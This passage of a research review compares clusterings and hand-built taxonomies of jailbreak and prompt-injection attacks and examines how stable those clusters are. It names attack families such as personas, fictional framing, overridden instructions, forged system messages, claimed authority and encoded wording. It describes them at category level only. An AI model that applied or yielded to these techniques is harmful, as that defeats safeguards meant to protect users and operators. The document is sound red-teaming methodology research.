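These figures are harder to interpret than the workshop paper's. Its test sets each had equal numbers of successes and failures, but the later sets seem to contain every attempt for a method. A probe that always predicted failure would then score 95% on a method that worked 5% of the time, and 10% on one that worked 90% of the time. A score below 0.5 may mean only that the probe predicted success too often or too rarely for that method. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that a universal feature could exist in a form their probes can't detect.

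The two lines of research conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ball and colleagues showed that one intervention could block many kinds of jailbreak, but an intervention that pushes a model towards refusing could do that even if the jailbreaks worked in different ways. For example, a bookshop that stops its chatbot from discussing novels at all blocks both the librarian role-play and the crossword clue. The probes only had to predict from the prompt which attempts would succeed, and they could fail at that even if all the successful attempts led to the same internal change.

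Clusters of activations indicate how a model represents attacks, but it is not yet known whether they mark separate weaknesses. One way to check would be to split a cluster in half, with near-copies kept in the same half, train a model to refuse one half, and test it on the other half and on attacks from other clusters. If the training protected the model against the other half but not against the other clusters, that would be good evidence that the cluster's attacks work for the same reason.

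## Which attack families recur

An attack family that appears in several corpora is less likely to be an artifact of one group of attackers or one embedding model. However, the corpora are hard to compare directly because researchers clustered different things with different methods.

| Corpus | What researchers compared | Grouping method | Groups | What the groups mostly are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
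| Anthropic transcripts | Whole conversations | BERTopic | 38 | Topics |
| STAR and three other collections | Whole conversations | Ward clustering | 20 | Topics |
| AttaQ | Questions, with scores for the answers | Four methods | Five examined per model | Topics |
| Gopher's questions | Questions | k-means | 100 | Topics and stock phrases |
| Cyberattack requests | Plain requests | k-means | 14 | Topics, loosely |
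| Claude conversations (Clio) | Summaries written by a model | k-means | Up to thousands | Topics |
| JailbreakHub | Prompts, by spelling | Louvain | 131 | Copied texts |
| Chat logs (WildTeaming) | Definitions of tactics | Similarity threshold | 5,688 | Descriptions of techniques |
| Search against Llama 3 70B | Requests and tactics, separately | HDBSCAN | 14 and 9 | Topics for requests, techniques for tactics |
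| Simulated scams | One speaker's turns | BERTopic, then sorting by hand | 10 | Techniques |
| 2025 agent competition | Successful attacks in one scenario | DBSCAN | Several | Techniques, roughly |
| 2026 agent competition | Descriptions of strategies | k-means, then merging by models and people | 27 | Techniques |
| Lambda's competition | Winning attacks | Not named | 10 | Techniques and scenarios |
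| Prompt-injection benchmarks | Templates without their requests | k-means | 10 or 33 | Techniques, mixed with each benchmark's wording |

Whole conversations and plain requests grouped by topic. Clusters based on attack technique mostly appeared when researchers had removed the topic before clustering, as Jiang and colleagues did with their definitions, or kept it constant, as Zou and colleagues did by staying within one scenario.

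### Families in more than one corpus

The next table lists the attack families that appear in at least two corpora. The last column shows weaker evidence, where researchers found the family by reading or labelling attacks, or where the family came into the corpus from another source.

| Family | What the attack does | Groups found in | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas and role-play | Gives the model a character for whom the forbidden answer is normal | JailbreakHub, chat logs, Claude conversations | Search against Llama 3 70B (inherited) |
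| Fictional framing | Sets the request in a story, simulation or imaginary world | JailbreakHub, chat logs, 2026 agent competition, prompt-injection benchmarks | Search against Llama 3 70B (inherited) |
| Overridden instructions | Cancels or replaces the developer's rules | JailbreakHub, prompt-injection benchmarks | 2025 agent competition (reading) |
| Claimed authority | Presents the request as made or approved by someone entitled to do so | Lambda's competition, prompt-injection benchmarks | Simulated scams (partly scripted) |
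| Forged context | Imitates a system notice, an earlier reply or the model's own reasoning | 2026 agent competition, prompt-injection benchmarks | 2025 agent competition (reading) |
| Control of output | Dictates how the reply opens or what form it takes | JailbreakHub, chat logs, prompt-injection benchmarks | |
| Disguised wording | Hides the request behind code words, encoding or altered spelling | Chat logs | Search against Llama 3 70B (inherited), LLMail-Inject (labels) |

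The search against Llama 3 70B doesn't add to the count because its tactics came from WildTeaming's collection. JailbreakHub and the chat logs may overlap, since anyone could paste a jailbreak from Reddit into a chatbot. The starting list that Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 also included personas and openings for the reply. The two agent competitions had the same organiser, and people who entered both could have reused attacks that worked.

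Fictional framing has the strongest evidence of independent discovery. Shen and colleagues found it by comparing the spelling of prompts, Dziemian and colleagues by linking similar attacks on agents, and Damianakis and Psounis by clustering templates from published benchmarks. The evidence from agents is weak, however, because the simulation group came from a single participant.

Disguised wording is the exception among these families. It was common in LLMail-Inject, but clustering produced it, rather than inheriting it, in only one corpus in the table.

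People tend to name clusters with terms they know from the jailbreak literature, so two teams that both report a "role-play" cluster may have drawn its boundary in quite different places.

### Lists made by people

Many researchers have defined attack categories by hand instead of clustering prompts. These taxonomies differ mainly because the researchers divided attacks by different principles.

*JailbreakRadar* (2024) sorts 17 attack methods by how the attacker produces the prompt. Its six categories include prompts written by people, prompts refined using feedback, and attacks that change the model's settings rather than the question. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a test of the filters that guard chatbots, uses 13 techniques in three groups: obfuscation, psychological tricks and manipulation of the prompt's structure. The seven families in *Guarding the Guardrails* are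 impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the training weakness they exploit. In one category, competing objectives, the model puts being helpful above being harmless. In another, mismatched generalisation, the attack uses something the model learned in its initial training that its safety training never covered. A third category covers small changes to a prompt that defeat thinly trained safeguards, and a fourth covers combinations of these.

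Different taxonomies can therefore put the same attack in different categories. For example, a search program may add a string of meaningless characters to a prompt that makes a model comply. BELLS-O classifies this as obfuscation, along with Base64. The taxonomy from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, puts the string under perturbation and Base64 under encoding.

### The MLCommons taxonomy

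*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) groups attacks into four families, which divide into eight categories and 17 mechanisms. Perturbation changes the spelling or phrasing of a request but keeps its meaning. Encoding Abuse changes how the text is represented, for example with Base64 or by wrapping it in a data format such as JSON. Overt Carriers make the attempt openly in ordinary language, for example with a persona or a command to ignore the rules. Composition & Ordering relies on how the parts of a prompt are arranged, as when harmless context leads up to a harmful request.

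MLCommons (2026) published the taxonomy in February 2026 as groundwork for the benchmark. MLCommons argued that organisations had been testing different informal collections of attacks and could not justify their claims of coverage.

The evidence came from a literature search that Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They searched four academic databases for work from 2015 to 2025 and added practitioners' lists, because several important jailbreaks had circulated there before anyone published a paper on them. They removed duplicates, screened titles and abstracts, and read the remaining papers in full. Sources had to be in English and describe an attack in enough detail to classify it. They left out attacks that need several turns, are hidden in documents or tamper with training.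 Under a separate rule, an attack can also be included if it has quickly become prominent, for example through press coverage or warnings from software vendors.

The researchers classified reusable kinds of attack rather than individual prompts. They drafted a tree of categories from existing taxonomies and their own knowledge, then placed the collected attacks in it. When an attack fitted two branches or none, they first tried to tighten the definitions, and split or merged branches only if that failed. They repeated this until a full round produced no changes.

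The taxonomy's prevalence figure for each mechanism is that mechanism's share of the evidence base. It reflects how often researchers and practitioners wrote about the mechanism, which may differ from how often attackers use it.

Each attack gets exactly one category, chosen by its dominant mechanism. Maple and colleagues want independent annotators to choose the same category, so that success rates for a category stay comparable between releases. If one prompt could count under both role-play and encoding, a change in either rate would be hard to interpret. Prompts with no clearly dominant mechanism are set aside for a future version.

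That exclusion makes the taxonomy look tidier than the attacks are. One of its stopping rules required every collected attack to fit exactly one category, and the attacks that would have been hard to place were outside its scope. JailbreakHub's Advanced prompts, which combine several techniques, might not fit anywhere in it.

In the October benchmark, Maple and colleagues applied the taxonomy to eight open-weight models, using 264 harmful requests. They implemented twelve attacks, at least one per category, and reported results for eleven. Role-play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas 32.8%. The rates for encoding, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation were between 12.0% and 14.9%, slightly above the 11.1% for the plain requests.

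With so few attacks per category, one strong or weak attack can decide a category's rate. The automatic judge also wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe in a separate set labelled by people. It must have flagged a smaller share in at least some of the benchmark's categories, since otherwise every category's measured rate would have been at least 37.9%. Its error rate on the benchmark's own answers is unknown. The gap between role-play and encoding is large enough to be interesting, but it could partly reflect the judge misclassifying unusual answers.

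### PIAtlas

Damianakis and Psounis built their taxonomy of prompt injections, called PIAtlas, by asking what an attacker can change while keeping the request the same. They describe a model as making six decisions about an instruction in its input, each based on a different part of the text. Each part gives one class:

- Instruction manipulation changes the command itself, for example by cancelling earlier instructions.
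- Structural spoofing fakes the source of the text, for example with an imitation system tag.
- Obfuscation makes the text harder for a filter to read.
- Social engineering supplies a reason to comply, such as a claim of authority.
- Scenario framing changes the situation, through a persona or an imaginary world.
- Output coercion restricts the reply, for example by forbidding a refusal.

The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 narrower forms. Unlike MLCommons, PIAtlas lets an attack have several labels. A language model labelled 8,663 templates and quoted the words behind each label. On a sample of 300, its labels scored 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques when compared with the first author's, where 1 means no missing or extra labels. This shows that a model can apply the definitions as their author intended, but it doesn't test whether an outsider would read them the same way.

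The typical benchmark template uses two classes and three techniques. Instruction manipulation appears in 99% of the templates, so the second class is usually the only one that distinguishes them. About 77% of the templates have one or two classes, so assigning one category per attack would lose important information mainly for the other 23%.

The researchers also compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier taxonomies and lists, which contain 1,488 categories. They matched 779 categories to at least one class and judged that the other 709 concern something else, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. No category required a seventh class. This is weaker evidence than it seems that six classes are enough, because any injection that fits no other class counts as instruction manipulation by default, so an unfamiliar technique could go unnoticed.

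According to the labels, the benchmarks that developers use to test defences have large gaps. InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, which test AI agents, contain almost only instruction manipulation and structural spoofing. AgentDojo and AgentDyn add social engineering and a little obfuscation. None of the four contains a scenario-framing template, so a defence could do well on all of them without being tested against a persona or a fictional setting. Only two sources have injections from all six classes, and they contain 154 and 20 templates.

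### An audit of benchmark coverage

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, looked for gaps across a wider range of attacks, including those that slow a service down or run up its costs. They started with 932 papers and had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract every attack that works on a deployed model. This gave 6,366 mentions, which they merged into 2,521 attacks.

Merging the names was hard because researchers name attacks inconsistently. GCG alone appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. The team needed more than 50 hand-written groups of variant names, with rules to keep specific methods from being merged into general terms such as "gradient-based". WildTeaming had a similar problem with GPT-4's names for tactics, and used an embedding model to merge them.

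Iyer and colleagues sorted the attacks into a taxonomy of 507 entries arranged in a grid. The four rows are the attacker's goals: harmful content, control of the model's tools, private information or disruption of the service. The six columns are the defences that the attacks get around. A language model did most of the sorting. People checked a sample of 200 and judged 92% correct, but a second model chose the same cell only 80.5% of the time.

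They then placed benchmarks in the grid. HarmBench covers four cells, all for harmful content. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover indirect injection aimed at controlling tools and obtaining private information. Together the three cover at most six of the 24 cells (25%), and three more benchmarks added no further cells. No benchmark tested attacks that disrupt the service, although published attacks have made models generate 46 times as much text as normal. None tested attacks on a model's internal workings either.

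The 25% figure counts every cell equally. Weighted by the number of taxonomy entries in each cell, the same benchmarks cover about 80%. Iyer and colleagues reject that weighting because it favors benchmarks that test what researchers already study most. Their objection is reasonable, but equal weighting is odd too, because it counts getting harmful content through obfuscation, which has 125 entries, the same as disrupting a service through obfuscation, which has one.

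The audit's researchers describe the three benchmarks as having no overlap, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells. One of those cells, stealing information through indirect injection, has no entries in the taxonomy. Since two benchmarks test this attack, it must have been left out of the taxonomy or filed elsewhere in it.

Measured coverage also depends on which categories we use. AgentDojo covers two of the 24 cells in the audit but four of the six classes in PIAtlas. Both studies find that popular benchmarks concentrate on a few kinds of attack, and that finding is well supported.

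### What clustering recovers

Damianakis and Psounis made the most direct comparison between clusters and human categories. They instructed the embedding model to represent how a prompt is built rather than the request it contains, then ran k-means on their benchmark templates without using the labels.

Agreement was measured with adjusted mutual information, which is how much an item's cluster reveals about its technique label beyond chance. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. With 33 clusters, the score was 0.51. Without the instruction, the same embedding model scored 0.36, which is lower than the 0.40 from grouping the templates by the benchmark they came from.

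The table shows which classes the ten-cluster version picked out. It compares each class's share of all templates with its highest share in any one cluster.

| Class | Share of all templates | Highest share in a cluster | Templates in that cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 100% | Several clusters |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 100% | 400 |
| Social engineering | 29% | 100% | 51 |
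| Scenario framing | 14% | 70% | 117 |
| Output coercion | 8% | 82% | 51 |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 21% | 117 |

Clustering recovered fake dialogue and claims of authority quite well, though the fake dialogue group is less impressive than its size suggests because its 400 templates use the same wording with 400 different tool names. Other techniques were merged. In one cluster of 968 templates, mostly from a single benchmark, 82% used social engineering and 48% used scenario framing. Clustering also split plain commands with added emphasis, which people would keep together. These commands make up most of two of the largest clusters, which come from different benchmarks.

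No cluster was mainly obfuscation, although nearly every human-made list has a category for it. Obfuscation techniques produce text that looks very different. Base64 looks like random letters, a euphemism looks like ordinary prose, and a request in another language looks like other text in that language. People group these techniques because they serve the same purpose, but there is no obvious reason for an embedding model to place them close together. WildTeaming got such groups only after GPT-4 had described the tactics in words.

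MLCommons's perturbation family should also be difficult to separate, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the request, and an encoder that places text by meaning will tend to put it beside the original. Overt Carriers are much easier, because a persona or an override adds a lot of recognisable text. Even so, clustering by edit distance split the personas in JailbreakHub into several lineages.

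Clustering prompts cannot recover some other categories. In *JailbreakRadar*, attacks on a model's settings use the original question unchanged, so their text is identical to a plain request. The training weaknesses that Peláez-González and colleagues describe explain why an attack works, and two prompts with the same wording could succeed for different reasons on different models. Disruption of a service is missing because most of the corpora consist of attempts to get harmful content or actions, with hardly any attempts at disruption.

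### The case for using both

The best argument for a human-made taxonomy is that its categories stay fixed. A developer can test for encoding attacks this year and next year and compare the results, whereas a new clustering may change the category boundaries. A taxonomy can also include attacks that are rare or absent in the data. Iyer and colleagues wrote 106 of their 507 entries for attacks that did not appear in any of their papers, including hidden messages in audio.

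A fixed list of attack types is poorly suited to finding new ones. Reviewers of Anthropic's transcripts often had to tag attacks as "other", whereas the clusters from the chat logs included some little-documented tactics. Clustering also gives a rough idea of how common each group is, at least in that corpus.

Maple and colleagues favour drafting a list from theory, grouping real attacks, and using each to correct the other. *Guarding the Guardrails* describes a similar approach, in which researchers refined a taxonomy after watching people attack models. People did the sorting in both cases, so neither study tests whether an algorithm would have led to the same changes.

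Clustering would be most useful where a taxonomy is weakest. In the taxonomy by Iyer and colleagues, 60 entries each hold at least ten distinct techniques, and one entry for altered images holds 126. Clustering the descriptions within such an entry could suggest how to divide it. MLCommons could also cluster the mixed prompts it sets aside, to see whether certain combinations recur and deserve their own categories.

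Damianakis and Psounis propose that red-teamers use the six classes to make sure every kind of attack gets tested, then vary the wording within each class. They haven't yet compared this with an unguided search.

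## How stable the clusters are

Rerunning a clustering can move attacks from one group to another even when the corpus stays the same. Anyone who uses the groups to decide what to fix needs to know how much movement to expect, but studies of attack clusters rarely report it.

The clusters can change with the random seed, the settings, the embedding model and the sample of attacks. The seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the starting centres in k-means or the sampling in UMAP. The settings include the number of clusters, the minimum cluster size and the choice of algorithm. The embedding model determines which prompts lie close together, and the sample determines which groups can form. To measure the effect of one of these, a researcher has to vary it and hold the other three fixed.

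HDBSCAN and agglomerative clustering are deterministic, so they return the same clusters for the same vectors. But many pipelines run them on UMAP's output, which changes from run to run.

### Measuring agreement

Cluster numbers are arbitrary. Cluster 3 in one run may hold the same prompts as cluster 17 in the next, so it makes no sense to compare the numbers directly. The Rand index compares pairs of prompts instead. Two clusterings agree on a pair if both put the prompts together or both keep them apart. With $n$ prompts, of which $a$ pairs are together in both clusterings and $b$ pairs are apart in both, the index is

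$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{a+b}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

Most pairs are apart in any clustering with many groups, so even unrelated clusterings can have a high Rand index. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this. In the form that *Anna Karenina Strikes Again* (2024), a study of clusters of students' answers, uses, it is

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\mathrm{RI}-E[\mathrm{RI}]}{1-E[\mathrm{RI}]}$$

where $E[\mathrm{RI}]$ is the average Rand index if someone kept the group sizes and dealt the prompts into the groups at random.

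Suppose one run groups six prompts as {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and another groups them as {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. Both runs put 1 with 2 and 5 with 6, and both keep the same eight pairs apart, so they agree on 10 of the 15 pairs and the Rand index is 0.67. Random groups of these sizes would agree on 8.4 pairs on average, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is (10 − 8.4)/(15 − 8.4), or 0.24.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI), which Damianakis and Psounis used to compare clusters with technique labels, has a similar correction for chance. It is 0.30 for the two runs above. AMI and ARI can differ a lot on larger data, so an AMI value shouldn't be compared with an ARI value.

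ARI can be low even when no prompts have moved between groups. If the second run had produced {1,2}, {3}, {4} and {5,6}, it would only have split the original groups, but the ARI would be 0.38. ARI also depends mostly on large clusters. A cluster of 400 prompts contains 79,800 pairs and a cluster of 20 contains 190, so a small cluster for a rare technique could disappear with almost no effect on the score.

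### Different random seeds

*TriTopic* (Egger, 2026) puts the ARI between runs of standard topic-modelling pipelines at about 0.72. This is only a rough guide, because the paper's introduction gives the figure without naming the texts or exact pipelines behind it, and the paper goes on to present a rival method.

The paper's detailed results come from four collections of ordinary text: newsgroup posts, two sets of news articles and abstracts of scientific papers. Egger ran each method with three seeds and measured how well the clusters matched the known categories, using normalised mutual information, which resembles AMI but isn't corrected for chance. BERTopic's score averaged 0.510 with a standard deviation of 0.026 across seeds, so every run matched the categories about equally well. The runs could still have produced different clusters, because one might separate sport cleanly and muddle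 politics while another did the opposite and got the same score.

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ibUMAP*, compared the clusters themselves, though on protein measurements from 56,962 single cells rather than text. They ran UMAP five times on the same data without fixing the seed, and clustered each result using HDBSCAN with the same settings. The layouts looked alike, and the distances between cells in one run had a median correlation of 0.937 with those in another.

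The clusters were much less alike, with a median ARI of 0.611. About 21% of cells changed assignment between two runs, even after the researchers matched the clusters to maximize overlap. The number of clusters ranged from 37 to 45.

Small movements can have such large effects partly because HDBSCAN chooses between a parent cluster and its children by comparing the parent's stability with the children's total. Suppose a parent with 300 prompts has a stability of 50 and its two children have a total of 49. HDBSCAN keeps the parent. If a rerun shifts a few prompts and raises the children's total to 51, HDBSCAN reports two clusters instead of one, although most of the 300 prompts have barely moved.

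The clusters remained unstable even when the map was steadier. Chen and colleagues developed their own version of UMAP, whose layouts had a distance correlation of 0.999 between runs, but the median ARI of the resulting clusters was 0.601, and 22% of cells changed assignment.

Clusters of attack prompts may be more or less stable than this. The researchers used a minimum cluster size of 10, which allows many small clusters that a slight shift can create or destroy. A larger minimum, such as the 150 that Harandizadeh and colleagues used for Anthropic's transcripts, would probably give more stable clusters.

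With a fixed seed, all five runs gave identical clusters. Fixing the seed lets other people reproduce a result but doesn't make it more robust, because another seed might have given different clusters. It also slowed standard UMAP from about 15 seconds to 49, since the program could no longer spread the work over several processor cores. Even with a fixed seed, a version of UMAP for graphics processors gave different layouts on the same machine for one of 71 datasets.

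Egger addresses instability by running the clustering many times and recording, for each pair of texts, the share of runs that put them together. A final clustering then uses those shares as similarities. In *TriTopic*'s tests, this method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.007 across seeds. The shares would also be worth publishing for an attack corpus, because they would show which prompts almost always stay with the same neighbours and which change neighbours between runs. The method can't correct a fault common to every run, such as an embedding model that doesn't capture attack technique.

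### Different algorithms and settings

In the best-documented comparison on jailbreaks, Shen and colleagues ran four community-detection algorithms on JailbreakHub's graph of similar prompts and chose Louvain for its modularity.

| Algorithm | Groups | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Louvain | 131 | 0.851 |
| Label propagation | 140 | 0.845 |
| Greedy modularity | 130 | 0.843 |
| Girvan–Newman | 127 | 0.803 |

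Neither column shows whether the algorithms put the same prompts together, even though the results look similar. For example, if six prompts form a ring, each linked only to its two neighbors, one algorithm could group them as {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and another as {2,3,4} and {5,6,1}. Both results have two groups of three and a modularity of 0.17, but only two pairs of prompts stay together in both, and the ARI is −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

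The four algorithms probably agreed much better than that on JailbreakHub. The graph probably consists of many separate pieces, and none of these algorithms normally joins unlinked pieces, so they would all treat a small isolated piece similarly. About 91% of Louvain's groups had fewer than nine prompts. The algorithms are more likely to disagree on the large, loosely linked groups, which are the ones Shen and colleagues named and tested.

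The comparison also covers only one similarity threshold, 0.5. Lowering it to 0.4 or raising it to 0.6 would add or remove links, which could change the groups more than switching algorithms would.

Users choosing the number of clusters benefit from knowing whether a higher number splits the existing groups or rearranges them. Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Moving Past Single Metrics*, tested this on 30,000 short biographies of Twitter users interested in politics. They embedded the biographies with MiniLM and clustered them with Gaussian mixture models, using every number of clusters from 1 to 20. These models are related to k-means but represent each cluster as a bell-shaped distribution.

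The AMI between clusterings with one number of clusters and the next was generally 0.7 to 0.8. Miller and Alexander also measured the largest share of each new cluster's members that came from a single earlier cluster. This share averaged above 0.8 for most numbers of clusters, and it was below half for only 8 of roughly 200 clusters. They concluded that new clusters mostly form by splitting old ones.

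That is a fair description of most of the clusters, but it understates the reshuffling. If going from ten equal clusters to eleven only split one in half, the AMI would be above 0.98. A value of 0.7 or 0.8 means many biographies also moved between the other clusters. An analyst who raises the number of attack clusters to examine role-play more closely could find that groups elsewhere in the corpus have changed too.

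*A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions* (Atzberger, Cech and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of settings, but it examined two-dimensional layouts rather than clusters. It produced 38,941 layouts of newsgroup posts, song lyrics and educational texts, using six ways of representing text and four projection methods, including UMAP. It then compared pairs of layouts that differed only by a small disturbance to the word counts, one setting, or the random seed.

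When a UMAP setting changed, the broad arrangement of the texts stayed fairly stable, but their nearest neighbours changed considerably. This matches what Chen and colleagues found with cells, where similar-looking maps led to different clusters. Density-based clustering depends heavily on near neighbours, so someone comparing two maps by eye could easily miss the changes that most affect the clusters.

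Atzberger and colleagues recommend t-SNE, another projection method, for stable maps. Their study doesn't show whether clusters computed from t-SNE layouts are also more stable.

One way to deal with sensitive settings is to look for a range in which changing them has little effect on the clusters. Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, tried 672 combinations of UMAP and HDBSCAN settings for this reason. They clustered the names of risk categories, such as "self-harm", from safety benchmarks to merge overlapping lists. They favoured combinations that left few noise points and gave about 15 to 20 clusters, the range they expected from existing taxonomies, and ended up with 17.

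Because the researchers aimed for that range, the 17 clusters are not independent evidence that harm divides into about that many kinds. Looking for a stable range is still better than picking the single best score. The ARI between neighbouring combinations would have shown how stable the chosen range was. The paper also gives a final value of 20 for one HDBSCAN setting, although the researchers tried only 0 and 0.1. This may be a misprint, but it is a problem for anyone repeating the work.

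### Choosing an embedding model by silhouette score

In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) clustered prompts from five collections used to test or train models for safety. They compared two embedding models (MiniLM and MPNet), two projection methods (UMAP and t-SNE) and two distance measures, and recorded the silhouette score and processing time for each combination.

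MiniLM with UMAP and Euclidean distance had one of the highest scores, about 0.47, and was the fastest among combinations with similar scores. The researchers then used k-means and reported six groups with a silhouette score of 0.472. They describe these groups as distinct categories of harm, including hate, self-harm, weapons, privacy and criminal planning.

The score shows that k-means could divide the points into fairly compact groups in the chosen projection, and Bennion and colleagues got nearly the same score when they reran the analysis. But two clusterings can both score 0.47 and group the prompts differently. The researchers had clustered the same prompts with both embedding models, so with little extra work they could have calculated the ARI between the results to see whether the six groups depended on choosing MiniLM.

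A high silhouette score in two dimensions is also weak evidence of distinct clusters in the original embeddings, because UMAP tends to pull linked points into tight clumps. To hold every method to the same standard, Egger measured silhouettes in the embedding space itself, where BERTopic averaged 0.063. The projection could account for much of the gap between 0.063 and 0.47, although Egger also used different texts and numbers of clusters.

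The number of clusters is uncertain too. The silhouette score was highest at six clusters, while the elbow method gave five. The researchers chose six partly because they expected more clusters based on an existing taxonomy. GPT-4 then labelled each cluster from four of its prompts, using the taxonomy's categories. Some of the resemblance between the clusters and the taxonomy therefore comes from these choices.

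Even a real separation between clusters may not match a distinction that people find meaningful. Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, point out that automatic scores often indicate success when human reviewers don't see it. For example, a corpus of English and Chinese prompts could get an excellent silhouette score from two clusters, one for each language.

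### Three encoders on one attack corpus

A brief literature search found no study that clustered one attack corpus with several embedding models and reported how well the resulting groups matched. Atzberger and colleagues used six text representations but compared layouts only within each representation.

Damianakis and Psounis came closest to testing stability. They clustered their prompt-injection templates with three encoder setups (F2LLM-14B, the same model instructed to focus on how a prompt is built, and Qwen3-8B) and scored each clustering against their own technique labels. The k-means results all have 33 clusters, while HDBSCAN determined the number from the data.

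| Encoder | k-means: silhouette | k-means: ARI with labels | HDBSCAN: clusters | HDBSCAN: noise | HDBSCAN: silhouette | HDBSCAN: ARI with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2LLM-14B | 0.091 | 0.137 | 4 | 70% | 0.319 | 0.050 |
| F2LLM-14B with instruction | 0.122 | 0.387 | 2 | 7% | 0.333 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.088 | 0.055 | 16 | 81% | 0.403 | −0.023 |

The clusters depend heavily on the encoder. With k-means, the ARI was seven times as high for F2LLM-14B with the instruction as for Qwen3-8B, so those two clusterings must differ substantially. HDBSCAN returned 2 to 16 clusters and left 7% to 81% of the templates as noise.

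The choice of algorithm mattered about as much. Switching from k-means to Ward clustering on the same F2LLM-14B embeddings, still with 33 clusters, lowered the ARI from 0.137 to 0.051 without the instruction and from 0.387 to 0.147 with it. Gaussian mixture models gave results close to those of k-means, at 0.120 without the instruction and 0.346 with it.

Agreement with the labels only indirectly indicates whether two encoders produce similar clusters. Ward clustering on F2LLM-14B and k-means on Qwen3-8B have almost the same ARI against the labels (0.051 and 0.055), but one could have recovered the fake dialogues and the other the claims of authority.

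The table also shows the risk of choosing a method by its silhouette score. HDBSCAN with Qwen3-8B has the highest score, but its clusters match the techniques no better than chance. The score leaves out the 81% of templates that HDBSCAN treated as noise. The silhouette score was a better guide among the methods that assigned every template to one of 33 clusters, where the highest-scoring clustering also matched the labels best.

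### Different samples of attacks

In their 2025 study of Twitter biographies, Miller and Alexander also tested how the choice of sample affected the clusters. For each number of clusters, they drew a random 80% of the biographies 100 times, clustered each sample and compared the result with the original clusters. In separate tests they changed the seed or kept only 80% of the numbers in each embedding. They describe the clusters as robust to all three changes.

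Dropping a fifth of an embedding's dimensions is a much milder change than switching to a different model. The remaining dimensions come from the same training and preserve most of the similarities between texts.

Random sampling can also make an attack corpus look more stable than it is, because the corpus may contain many near-copies. Suppose one crowdworker wrote 40 versions of the same template. A random 80% of the corpus would keep about 32 of them, enough to form the cluster again. If the researcher instead left out all of that worker's prompts, the cluster would disappear. A red team usually wants to know whether another group of attackers would produce the same clusters, so it makes more sense to leave out all of a person's prompts, or a whole family of copied text, than to leave out single prompts.

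A fixed minimum cluster size causes the opposite problem. If a corpus contains 20 attacks of some kind and the minimum is 15, a random 80% of the corpus will contain fewer than 15 of them about a fifth of the time, and the cluster will fail to form just because the sample is smaller. The minimum should shrink in proportion to the sample, to 12 in this case. The same effect makes it hard to compare runs of different sizes, such as the two automated searches whose successful requests formed 14 and 24 clusters.

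When a corpus combines several sources, another useful check is to leave out one source at a time. In the data that Bennion and colleagues used, two of the five collections had median prompt lengths of over 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other three. One of these two focused on privacy and the other on self-harm. If the privacy group no longer formed without the privacy-focused collection, it might reflect that collection's style more than a kind of harm.

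### A test that would fill the gap

The templates that Damianakis and Psounis clustered would be a good first corpus for testing stability, because they come with technique labels and a known source. Anthropic's transcripts would make a useful second corpus, since their worker ID numbers let researchers leave out one person's attacks at a time. The researchers would fix a standard pipeline in advance and then change one part at a time.

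| What changes | Suggested runs | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 seeds | Keep every run, including odd ones |
| Settings | A grid of neighbours, dimensions and cluster sizes, plus three algorithms | Choose the grid before seeing any results |
| Embedding model | At least five, from different developers | Use the same number of clusters for each |
| Sample | 20 samples, each without a fifth of the workers or sources | Compare only the attacks that both samples contain |

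For each row, the researchers would calculate the ARI and AMI between every pair of runs. The seed runs are the baseline for the rest. If two seeds give an ARI of 0.70 and two embedding models give 0.65, the choice of model adds little variation beyond what the seed causes. If the models give 0.25, anyone who publishes clusters from a single model should say that the groups may be specific to that model.

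The measured agreement between two HDBSCAN runs depends on how noise points are counted. Chen and colleagues got an ARI of 0.615 for one pair of runs when they counted noise as its own group, and 0.656 when they used only the cells that both runs had assigned to clusters. A study of attacks should report both figures, along with the share of attacks that both runs clustered. Otherwise two runs could appear to agree well because both discarded most of the corpus.

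The test should also score each cluster separately, since an overall score can stay high even when a small cluster is lost. For each cluster in the standard run, the researchers could find the cluster that overlaps with it most in each of the other runs, and divide the number of attacks the two share by the number that are in either. A cluster of 50 attacks whose best match has 60, with 40 shared, would score 40/70, or 0.57. The published table of clusters could include each one's average score across the runs, so that readers would know which clusters to rely on.

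Stable clusters can still reflect a property other than the one being studied. If every encoder groups the templates by benchmark, the clusterings will agree closely but provide no information about technique. The researchers should therefore also compare each clustering with the labels for topic, technique and source.

Researchers could also ask people to name the clusters, with some randomly formed groups mixed in. People readily see patterns in noise, so Miller and Alexander included such a control in their 2024 study, where 39 reviewers named and rated clusters of Twitter biographies. If reviewers named the random groups of attacks as confidently as the real clusters, the names would be poor evidence that the real clusters are meaningful.

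None of this would take much computing. Chen and colleagues ran UMAP and HDBSCAN on nearly 57,000 cells in about 50 seconds with a fixed seed, so a hundred such runs would take less than an hour and a half. Text embeddings have more dimensions than the cell data and would take longer, but an ordinary desktop computer could probably finish the clustering within a day.

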